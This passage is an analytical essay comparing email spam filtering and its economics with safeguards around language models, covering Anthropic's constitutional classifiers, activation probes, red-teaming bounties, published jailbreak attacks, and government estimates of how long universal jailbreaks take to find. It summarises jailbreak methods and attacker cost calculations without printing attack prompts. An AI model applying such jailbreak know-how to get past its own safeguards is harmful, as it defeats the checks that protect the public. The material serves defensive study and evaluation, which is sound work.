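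*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. Teesside University reports that Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. The sample is small, and Gmail did far worse than in the test by Afane and colleagues. Tests like these may also miss much of what protects real inboxes, because a few messages sent to test accounts don't generate the sending history and user complaints that a large campaign does.

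Defenders can also use language models. Heiding and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. But this was a laboratory test, and running a large model on every incoming message would be expensive. In the same study, 54% of recipients clicked a link in phishing emails written entirely by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Rewriting spam no longer has to make it less persuasive, although Graham had expected that it would.

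### How much spam gets through

Nearly all the figures for whole services come from the providers, which choose what to count. Yahoo also reports catching 99.9% of spam, according to Hotoğlu and colleagues. Microsoft instead reports the amount of spam in the inbox. In *90% less spam in Hotmail, 15% less spam on the Internet*, it says this fell from 5% to 3% in a year and was 90% below its 2006 peak.

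These measures can make the same filter look very different. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam and the filter delivers all 200 legitimate ones. If 3% of the inbox is spam, about six spam messages got through, and the filter caught 99.2%. If 5% of the inbox is spam, the filter caught 98.7%. Raising the catch rate by half a percentage point therefore removes about 40% of the spam users see.

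Missed spam is also easy to undercount. If a provider relied on users' reports and users reported one missed spam in five, a filter that appeared to catch 99.9% of spam would catch about 99.5%. Hotmail's practice of asking volunteers about random messages avoids much of this error. False positives are just as easy to undercount, because people seldom look for legitimate mail in their spam folders.

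Spammers persisted as filters improved. Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, according to Goodman and colleagues, even though only a small fraction of it reached users. Microsoft reported a later fall in spam across the internet, but attributed this partly to prosecutions and the shutdown of networks of infected computers.

### Why the filters kept working

Goodman and colleagues found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Even hourly updates can be too slow. Yerazunis described a spammer who reached every account on a small site in less than ten seconds, before anyone could have read and reported the message. He recommended planting dummy addresses where spammers would find them. Any mail sent to such an address must be spam, so a filter can block the sender without waiting for a person to label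 the message.

Using several independent signals also made evasion harder. A spammer who finds wording that gets past a learned classifier will want to send it to millions of people, but a system that matches copies of known spam can then recognise it. To evade both, the spammer has to vary the message while keeping every version acceptable to the classifier. Language models have made it easier to produce many versions with little effort, but they don't improve the sender's reputation.

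Large providers saw attacks early because they had so many users. Hotmail could combine information from hundreds of millions of users, so the first recipients of a campaign helped protect the rest. Graham had suggested waiting to filter mail until the user opens the inbox, by which time thousands of others might have seen the same spam. Combining information across users helps much less against an email written for one person.

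Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages contributed. Providers changed many things together, and Bursztein recommends releasing several changes at once so that attackers can't work out which one stopped them. This makes it just as hard for outside researchers to tell which change worked.

A language-model developer can also update its classifiers, combine signals and watch for patterns across many users. But spam filters get much of their information from recipients, who dislike spam and can report it with one click. Someone who jailbreaks a model has no reason to report the jailbreak, so the developer has to find it some other way.

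## What spam earns its senders, and measures taken outside the filter

When Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam as a game, they had to make up the value of a delivered message. The real value determines how good a filter has to be, because a spammer stops when a campaign no longer pays. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, give the condition for a profitable campaign:

conversion rate × profit per sale > cost of delivering one message

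The conversion rate is the share of messages that lead to a sale. Postal advertisers pay roughly $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, and about 2% of recipients respond. In 2008, spammers could reportedly hire someone to deliver a million emails for under $80, or less than eight cents per thousand, so they could profit from a response rate thousands of times lower.

### A campaign measured from the inside

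Kanich and colleagues measured a conversion rate by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's master servers sent instructions through some infected machines, called proxies, to others, called workers, which sent the spam. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the instructions passing through them. The workers still sent spam to the people on Storm's lists, but the links led to the researchers' harmless copies of the advertised sites.

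One copy imitated an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
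| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, which is $7.86 per million messages. Online pharmacies typically paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%, so the spammer's share was at most about $3.93 per million. Delivering the messages at the reported market price would have cost more than $25,000, while the commission would have been less than $1,400.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners were running the campaign themselves, because it targeted almost the same mix of email domains as the campaigns that spread Storm to new computers, which only the owners would have run. If so, the owners did not pay the market price for delivery, and their main expense was the programmers who maintained the software.

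These figures are rough. With only 28 sales, sampling error alone means the true revenue could be anywhere from about $5 to $11 per million messages. Some buyers' cards might have failed, and some buyers might have ordered again. The researchers estimated that they handled 1.5% of Storm's workers, and that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam if it sent continuously. They warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

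### What happens when a filter halves delivery

Raising a filter's catch rate from 99% to 99.5% halves the spam that gets through. If every provider did this and sales fell in proportion, the spammer's commission would fall from $3.93 to $1.96 per million messages sent. The effect on profit depends on what the spammer pays for delivery, and the two delivery costs in this table are only examples.

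| Delivery cost per million messages | Profit before | Profit after delivery halves |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.93 | $0.96 |
| $3 | $0.93 | −$1.04 |

The first spammer can recover the lost profit by sending about three times as much spam. The second loses money on every additional message and has to stop, even though the filter still misses one spam in 200.

In practice, providers don't all improve together. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the Gmail inbox, 2 in 100,000 reached Yahoo's and none reached Hotmail's. A commercial filter at their university let through 131 in 100,000. They also found many small email domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Storm's customers were probably concentrated at domains with weaker protection, so an improvement at Gmail alone would have reduced its income only slightly.

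Smaller providers could get some of the benefits of a large one by using a shared blocklist. Kanich and colleagues tracked a blocklist of computers that had sent spam to trap addresses. It eventually included 81% of the workers that reported back on their deliveries. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any spamming instructions, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. Most domains accepted a smaller share of a worker's messages once it was listed.

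The value of a success also varies between campaigns. Storm also sent messages that disguised the botnet's software as an electronic postcard to get people to install it. About 124 million of these messages led to 541 infections, a conversion rate more than 50 times that of the pharmacy campaign. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day to the botnet. Halving delivery might make the pharmacy business unprofitable but still leave Storm gaining thousands of computers a day.

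### The cost to everyone else

The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million, or about $1 for every $100 that spam cost Americans.

The cost estimate depends on how much time people lose to spam and what that time is worth. The revenue estimate relies on a few studies of infiltrated spam operations, including Storm, so it could be far too high or too low if those operations were unusual.

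Rao and Reiley also put the price of delivery at $20 to $50 per million messages. Prices in an illegal market are hard to check, and this range is lower than the $80 reported in 2008. Even at $20, a spammer who earned $49 per sale would need one sale for every 2.4 million messages to break even, while the Storm campaign made one for every 12.4 million. Anyone who paid these prices and made a profit must have had a higher response rate than Storm or earned more from each customer.

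Because spam costs other people much more than it earns its senders, even an expensive measure could be worthwhile if it made spamming unprofitable. But Rao and Reiley warned that many policy proposals overlook spammers' ability to adapt. Past attempts to cut off spammers' money and equipment support this warning.

### Cutting off payment

A spammer needs a web address, a computer to host the shop, a supplier of goods and a bank that will accept card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the hardest of these to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and traced the links that advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. These led to 45 sales organisations, most of which paid spammers a commission.

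The researchers then tried to buy goods from the main organisations. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 received card authorisation, and these payments went through only 13 banks. Three banks served the organisations behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. The 95% is a share of advertising, because the researchers could not see how much each organisation sold.

Spammers also relied heavily on a few companies for web addresses, and a single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the addresses. These were easy to replace, since a new one could cost less than a dollar. For hosting, criminals could buy access to a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and the payment company could keep some of the seller's money if problems arose.

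Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks known to serve these sellers. Investigators could find a seller's new bank by making another test purchase, probably faster than the seller could open another account. Defenders who rely on filters can rarely respond faster than attackers adapt. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

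They had not tested the proposal and expected political difficulties. The sales might also be legal in the countries where the banks operated. Late in 2011, brand owners began a related campaign, making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. The sellers adapted, but at considerable cost. Some sellers of pirated software closed, at least temporarily, while others removed the complaining company's products and kept their bank accounts. Many pharmacies moved to new banks or misreported what they were selling, and some demanded identity documents from new customers, which drove real buyers away.

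### Taking the control servers offline

The best-documented action against spammers' equipment came in November 2008, when the internet providers of McColo, an American hosting company, cut it off. McColo housed the control servers for botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The providers acted after seeing evidence of this.

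Estimates of the immediate effect varied widely. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, reports a 70% fall in the mail its business security service handled. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw a fall of about 60% and noted that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. It suggested that the low figures came from counting spam only after a blocklist had removed much of it.

The difference matters because users see only the spam that their provider fails to block. Richard Clayton of Cambridge University studied mail arriving at one medium-sized internet provider before and after the shutdown. He found that recipients did not benefit equally and that some anti-spam methods became less effective, according to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009). One possible explanation is that McColo's botnets had sent a lot of spam that blocklists caught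 easily, so the remaining spam was harder to catch on average.

The shutdown did not clean the infected computers. When McColo regained a connection for a few hours, Spamhaus saw McColo's botnets sending spam again before another company cut the connection.

Spam began to increase after two weeks. By late January, Google's figure was 156% above its low point, or about 77% of the level before the shutdown. It returned to the old level in the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. These figures imply that cutting off one company prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam, a substantial but temporary benefit.

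The spammers may also have become harder to stop. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that they were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, or limiting their volume to avoid exposing another hosting company. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of spam-sending regions sent less after the shutdown, but the total volume still recovered.

### Making senders identify themselves

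Email was designed without a reliable way to check who sent a message, so a spammer could put a bank's address in the "from" line. With sender authentication, a domain's owner can publish information that receiving servers use to check whether a message came from that domain. A filter can then use the domain's history to classify the message, with less risk of counting a forgery against the real bank.

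Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%. In February 2024, Google introduced stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe.

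Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures and adds that 2.5 million domains set up authentication or a related policy in the first sixty days of the year. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in the rules' success. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

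The figures show that many senders changed their behaviour, but not how much spam disappeared. Some of the unauthenticated mail came from legitimate companies that had not configured their systems properly. A spammer can also buy a domain and authenticate its mail correctly. The rules make it harder to use someone else's reputation, so spammers have to build a reputation for their own domain, then start again with a new one when providers begin blocking it.

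### Attackers who need volume and attackers who need one success

All these measures work by reducing spammers' revenue or raising their costs. A spammer who needs millions of deliveries to make a small profit is vulnerable to both, so even a filter that misses some spam can make spamming unprofitable. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who needs only one success.

A filter that stops 99.9% of harmful messages blocks 99.9% of an ordinary spammer's deliveries. But if each message has an independent chance of getting through, a criminal who needs only one fraudulent email to reach a company's finance department has a 95% chance of success after about 3,000 attempts. At $80 per million emails, those attempts cost 24 cents. If a better filter halves the share of messages that get through, the criminal needs about 6,000 attempts for the same chance of success, which cost 48 cents.

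Real attempts are not independent. A filter may block every version of a crude message, and thousands of attempts on one company would attract attention. But an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer than 3,000 attempts.

People who misuse language models include both kinds of attacker. Someone who wants a model to write thousands of scam messages a day needs it to comply cheaply and often, so frequent blocks and account closures could make the scam unprofitable. Someone who wants working code for one valuable break-in may need only one complete answer. If the developer closed each account after ten blocked requests and a new account cost $10, 3,000 blocked attempts would use up 300 accounts and cost about $3,000. That would ruin a business with Storm's profit margins, but it would not deter a thief who expected to steal a million dollars, or a government that did not need a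 profit.

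## Tests of filters placed around language models

In 2024, neither filters nor training could reliably stop an attacker who needed only one complete answer from a language model. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to prevent models from helping with a single task, making a bomb. They tested refusal training, further training against jailbreaks, and classifiers on the model's input and output, but none fully solved the problem. Their own classifier, which read the whole conversation, did better but still failed in some cases. The result was discouraging for both filters and training, because one narrow topic should be easier to defend than harm in general.

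Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks would always succeed and asked how quickly a filter could recover. They introduced Rapid Response, the method of retraining on caught jailbreaks that Huang and colleagues later poisoned. Given one example of each type of attack, the best version cut the success rate of those types by a factor of more than 240, and that of related attacks it had no examples of by a factor of more than 15. As in Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment, the attackers could not respond to the retrained filter. Anthropic adopted the method, but the method needs a jailbreak to learn from, so a developer also needs a filter that works before any have been caught.

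### Building a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a filter, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question, because making such a weapon takes many steps. A person without scientific training cannot check the answers and so needs detailed, reliable ones throughout, which a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would not provide.

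The work starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The researchers found the harmless list essential for keeping the classifier from blocking too much.

The researchers then generate training examples with a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any examples in which the first model refused by accident. The researchers create more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they also have a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add a lot of harmless text collected from contractors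 so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

With these examples they train two classifiers, both language models. The first reads the user's request. The second reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Chatbots usually show users an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waited for the complete answer would either delay every answer or act after the user had read it.

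Training the second classifier is awkward because each label describes a complete answer, while the classifier has to judge from part of one. The system also cannot take back a decision to stop, so what matters in use is the highest score so far, not the latest score. But training on the highest score alone corrects the classifier at only one token per example, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

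score used in training = (1 − ω) × latest score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the classifier gives one token a score of 0.7 and the next a score of 0.3, the second token counts as 0.3 at the start of training, 0.5 when ω reaches one half, and 0.7 once ω reaches 1.

To cover a new kind of harm, the developer writes new rules and generates new examples. The developer still has to retrain the classifiers, but does not have to wait for real attacks to learn from.

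### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic's researchers continued to attack their own system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that neither of the two classifiers checked the request and the answer together. This was a weakness because some answers look harmless without the request. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about coded answers relied on the same weakness.

The attacks that used this weakness also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Disguise therefore makes jailbreaks less useful, as padding can make spam less persuasive. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that a better attack might weaken the model less.

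The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which first judges the request alone, then keeps judging the request and answer together as the model writes. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the researchers made two changes to reduce this.

The first change was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses about three times as much compute. The small classifier never blocks anything itself, so a false alarm only uses a little extra computing time, and the developer can make it very sensitive. If the better classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and checks a tenth of the traffic, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, less than half of what running the better classifier on everything would use. However, the better classifier can't catch what the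 small one misses.

The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that 0.43, so the second change replaced that stage with a linear probe. As a language model writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, much as a linear spam filter adds up evidence from words. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so only this weighted sum is extra work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example based on Google's Gemma 3 models, where a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

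A probe trained in the simplest way did poorly, but two adjustments helped. The first averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. The second dealt with openings that harmful and harmless answers share. If half the training answers that begin with a certain innocent sentence later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that sentence towards 50%. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe could then score the opening as harmless and raise the score only when harmful content appeared, but training penalized it heavily for a confident mistake on a harmless answer.

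In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then judges each escalated exchange by a weighted average of the two scores, with the probe's score weighted at 55%. On a collection of about 7,000 earlier attacks, combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the probe and the classifier ranking the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did. A developer may therefore gain more by adding a second layer that works differently from the first than by adding a more accurate one.

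Other developers now use activations too. OpenAI added classifiers that read them to its defences against cyber misuse of GPT-5.6.

### Automated tests

The main automated test in *Constitutional Classifiers* placed filters for chemical weapons content around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques kept out of the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. An attempt succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. The success rate was 86% with refusal training alone and 4.4% once the classifiers were added.

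The classifiers increased running costs by 23.7%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on students and chemists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions to act as the classifier but no further training, let more attacks through, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more than the trained classifiers.

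The researchers tested the 2026 system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, the kind of trial run that Bursztein recommended for spam filters. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says it uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself.

The 0.05% and earlier 0.38% refusal figures come from different models, periods and samples, and the 2025 filter covered only chemical weapons, so comparing them does not establish that refusals fell by a factor of more than seven. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also rebuilt the older design and compared four systems more directly. In the table, a "serious jailbreak" is a single technique that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

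| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third between the first system and the last, though the last refused slightly more than the two before it. Cost fell much more, and that result is less open to doubt. A refusal rate is not quite a false positive rate, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles a million requests would block 500 of them, however many of those were harmful.

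The final system had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate it would have had about four, but with counts this small the difference could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. This is reasonable evidence that judging the request and answer together helps, but it does not show which of the three systems is strongest.

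### People paid to break the filters

Automated tests replay known attacks. In red-teaming, the developer invites people to attack the system and lets them learn from failed attempts. The counts of serious jailbreaks above come from red-teaming. The next table compares the red-teaming of the final 2026 system with two earlier exercises that had different rules.

| Exercise | Estimated hours | Largest reward | Standard for a universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks found |
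|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 | $15,000 | Ten questions, each answered with half an unguarded model's detail | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 | $20,000 | Eight questions answered with one technique | One |
| 2026 system with probe | 1,736 | $35,000 | Eight questions, each answered with half an unguarded model's detail | None |

For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They included academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which of their answers had passed. They spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours on the work, with a best estimate of 4,720.

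Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, and none answered all ten. At a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the highest total for any one person across all their reports was six. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than thirty answered the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

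The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold access to a model behind it. A filter that blocks so much should also be hard to get past. The exercise therefore showed that a filter could hold against determined people for thousands of hours, but not that a usable one could.

The researchers also thought the answers in many of the better-scoring reports were less useful than their scores suggested. These reports had reworded a question until it was close to innocent, or had drawn out very long answers that gained points through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

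*Constitutional Classifiers* uses the best participant's six out of ten to illustrate an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers for a whole process. If the process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance at each, the chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can keep trying, or look up the missing steps elsewhere, will do better.

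Anthropic then ran a week-long public test of a version that refused far fewer requests. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The estimated effort was of the same order as for the prototype, so the difference in results may come from the lower refusal rate, the larger number of people or the different questions, but nobody has determined which.

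On the 2026 system, participants found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and it was not universal. In the preceding version, a cascade of two classifiers, the reward programme found no universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme's failure to find jailbreaks therefore partly reflects who took part. A government could use its own specialists instead of relying on people who answer an advertisement, and $35,000 would matter little to it.

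The prompts from the 2025 exercise also allowed a rare direct comparison of filtering with training. The researchers ran a random tenth of the prompts against several arrangements of the same model. Without safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore stopped about one in eight of the attacks that succeeded without it, and the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest.

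This result strongly favours the filters, but it covers only one model and one kind of training. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to refuse harmful requests in general, not specifically to resist jailbreaks about weapons, whereas the classifiers were built only to stop such jailbreaks. These classifiers also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved pair of classifiers refused about 1.74% and did better still on the same prompts, but the people who wrote those prompts had never had a chance to attack the improved pair.

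### Older attacks against public filters

Anthropic ran all these exercises on its own products. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of filters that other developers can use. The researchers ran ten published attacks against seven models, most of them small or old, and checked the requests and answers with six filters. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

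Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well jailbreaks work by testing models without filters. Many attacks that worked on over 90% of requests to an unprotected model produced prompts that a filter could easily recognise.

However, "at least one filter" is a generous standard, because a developer must choose filters before knowing which attacks to expect. PromptGuard, the filter that caught the most, also flagged every harmless request, so it was useless for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows how three of the other filters performed on requests without a jailbreak.

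| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| LlamaGuard, from Meta | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 7.2 seconds |

Jailbreaks widened the differences between filters. LlamaGuard let through 48% of the attempts made with one attack on GPT-4o, while o3 let through at most 9% with any attack on any model. These figures include attempts in which the model refused or gave a useless answer, so they overstate how much harmful content got past the filters. Each o3 check cost about a cent, or roughly $9,600 per million requests, and took several seconds. A cascade would avoid most of that expense on ordinary traffic.

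The false positives are also less alarming because the test was much harder than everyday use: each harmless request shared its topic with a harmful one. For example, the filters wrongly flagged requests for a history of bomb technology and for a poem about the Holocaust. Historians and novelists may well send such requests, but most users seldom do.

The larger limitation is that most of the ten attacks were designed to get past a model's training rather than a filter. The tests by Xin and colleagues resemble the early experiments in which spammers added words at random, before anyone had used a filter's verdicts to choose the words.

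### How long experts need

Attacks succeed much more often when they are tuned to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated twelve published defences, most of them on more than 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can defeat a system of several filters and a trained model one layer at a time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

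If every defence is eventually bypassed, the useful measurement is how long that takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Bypassing the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. This is less reassuring than Anthropic's finding that two attacks reduced the accuracy of answers.

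According to the institute, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours came from several measures that companies introduced together, including better refusal training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of jailbreaks. As with Gmail's many simultaneous changes, an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

Differences between topics suggest that filters make models harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that finding a universal jailbreak for a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other forbidden topics. We would expect this gap if much of the resistance comes from classifiers, because a classifier built from rules about weapons gives no protection on subjects that the rules leave out. But companies may also have concentrated their refusal training on biology,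 and the institute adds that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying people.

Results vary about as much between companies as between topics. The same talk gives times from about 30 minutes to five hours for different providers' latest models. The institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

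FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

A cost of $14,000 would deter most people who want a forbidden answer out of curiosity, but not an ambitious thief. The attacker also pays it only once, whereas replacing closed accounts is a recurring cost. An attacker who gets 10,000 answers from one universal jailbreak before the developer blocks it has paid $1.40 for each, and publishing or selling the jailbreak spreads the cost over even more answers. The value of a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on how soon the developer finds it.

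Recent tests on cyber misuse suggest that experts can still work faster than these prices imply. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

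The next model went through a similar cycle. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. These findings can be consistent with FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI used its own set of attacks and tested the released model, which included OpenAI's fixes.

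Estimates of time to bypass in these tests range from minutes to about a hundred hours. The upper figure is the time one participant reported needing for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's exchange classifier. The tests provide much less evidence about time to respond, because in each case the testers told the developer what they had found, which a real attacker would not do.

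## Tests of safety controls built in during training

Retraining a model to stop a jailbreak may affect everything else the model does. A developer who changes only a filter avoids this risk.

Developers can teach a model to refuse, alter the activations that lead to a harmful answer, or keep dangerous material out of the text it learns from.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Adversarial training adds disguised requests, much as Lowd and Meek added padded spam to their filters' training mail. Consistency training teaches the model to treat a plain request and its disguised version the same way.

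Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down what a request was really asking for before answering it. They used 100 disguised harmful requests, each with an explanation of its hidden purpose and a refusal. They added at least five times as many harmless requests, also with explanations, so the models would not treat every request as suspicious.

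They then ran an automated attack called PAIR, with up to 45 attempts at each harmful request. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt got a fully harmful answer.

| Model | No extra training | Extra training on plain refusals | Training to state the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 98% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 96% | 40% |

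All three models already refused every undisguised harmful request, so more training on plain refusals taught them almost nothing useful. It also made them refuse harmless questions more often. Yeo and colleagues measured this with 250 questions that only sound alarming, such as how to "smash" an exam. Training on intentions reduced these refusals for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. The method requires some extra computation in use, because the model writes an explanation before every answer.

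Yeo and colleagues argue for training over classifiers, partly because PAIR still succeeded on more than half of requests when they put a classifier around Llama. But they tested only two classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3, and did not try a filter built for one kind of harm, such as Anthropic's. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the moderation service and a version of LlamaGuard both caught fewer harmful requests than OpenAI's o3. The intention-trained models therefore did better than two weak filters, which is poor evidence that training works better than filtering in general. Nobody has run PAIR against these models and the stronger filters under the same conditions.

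### Matching activations

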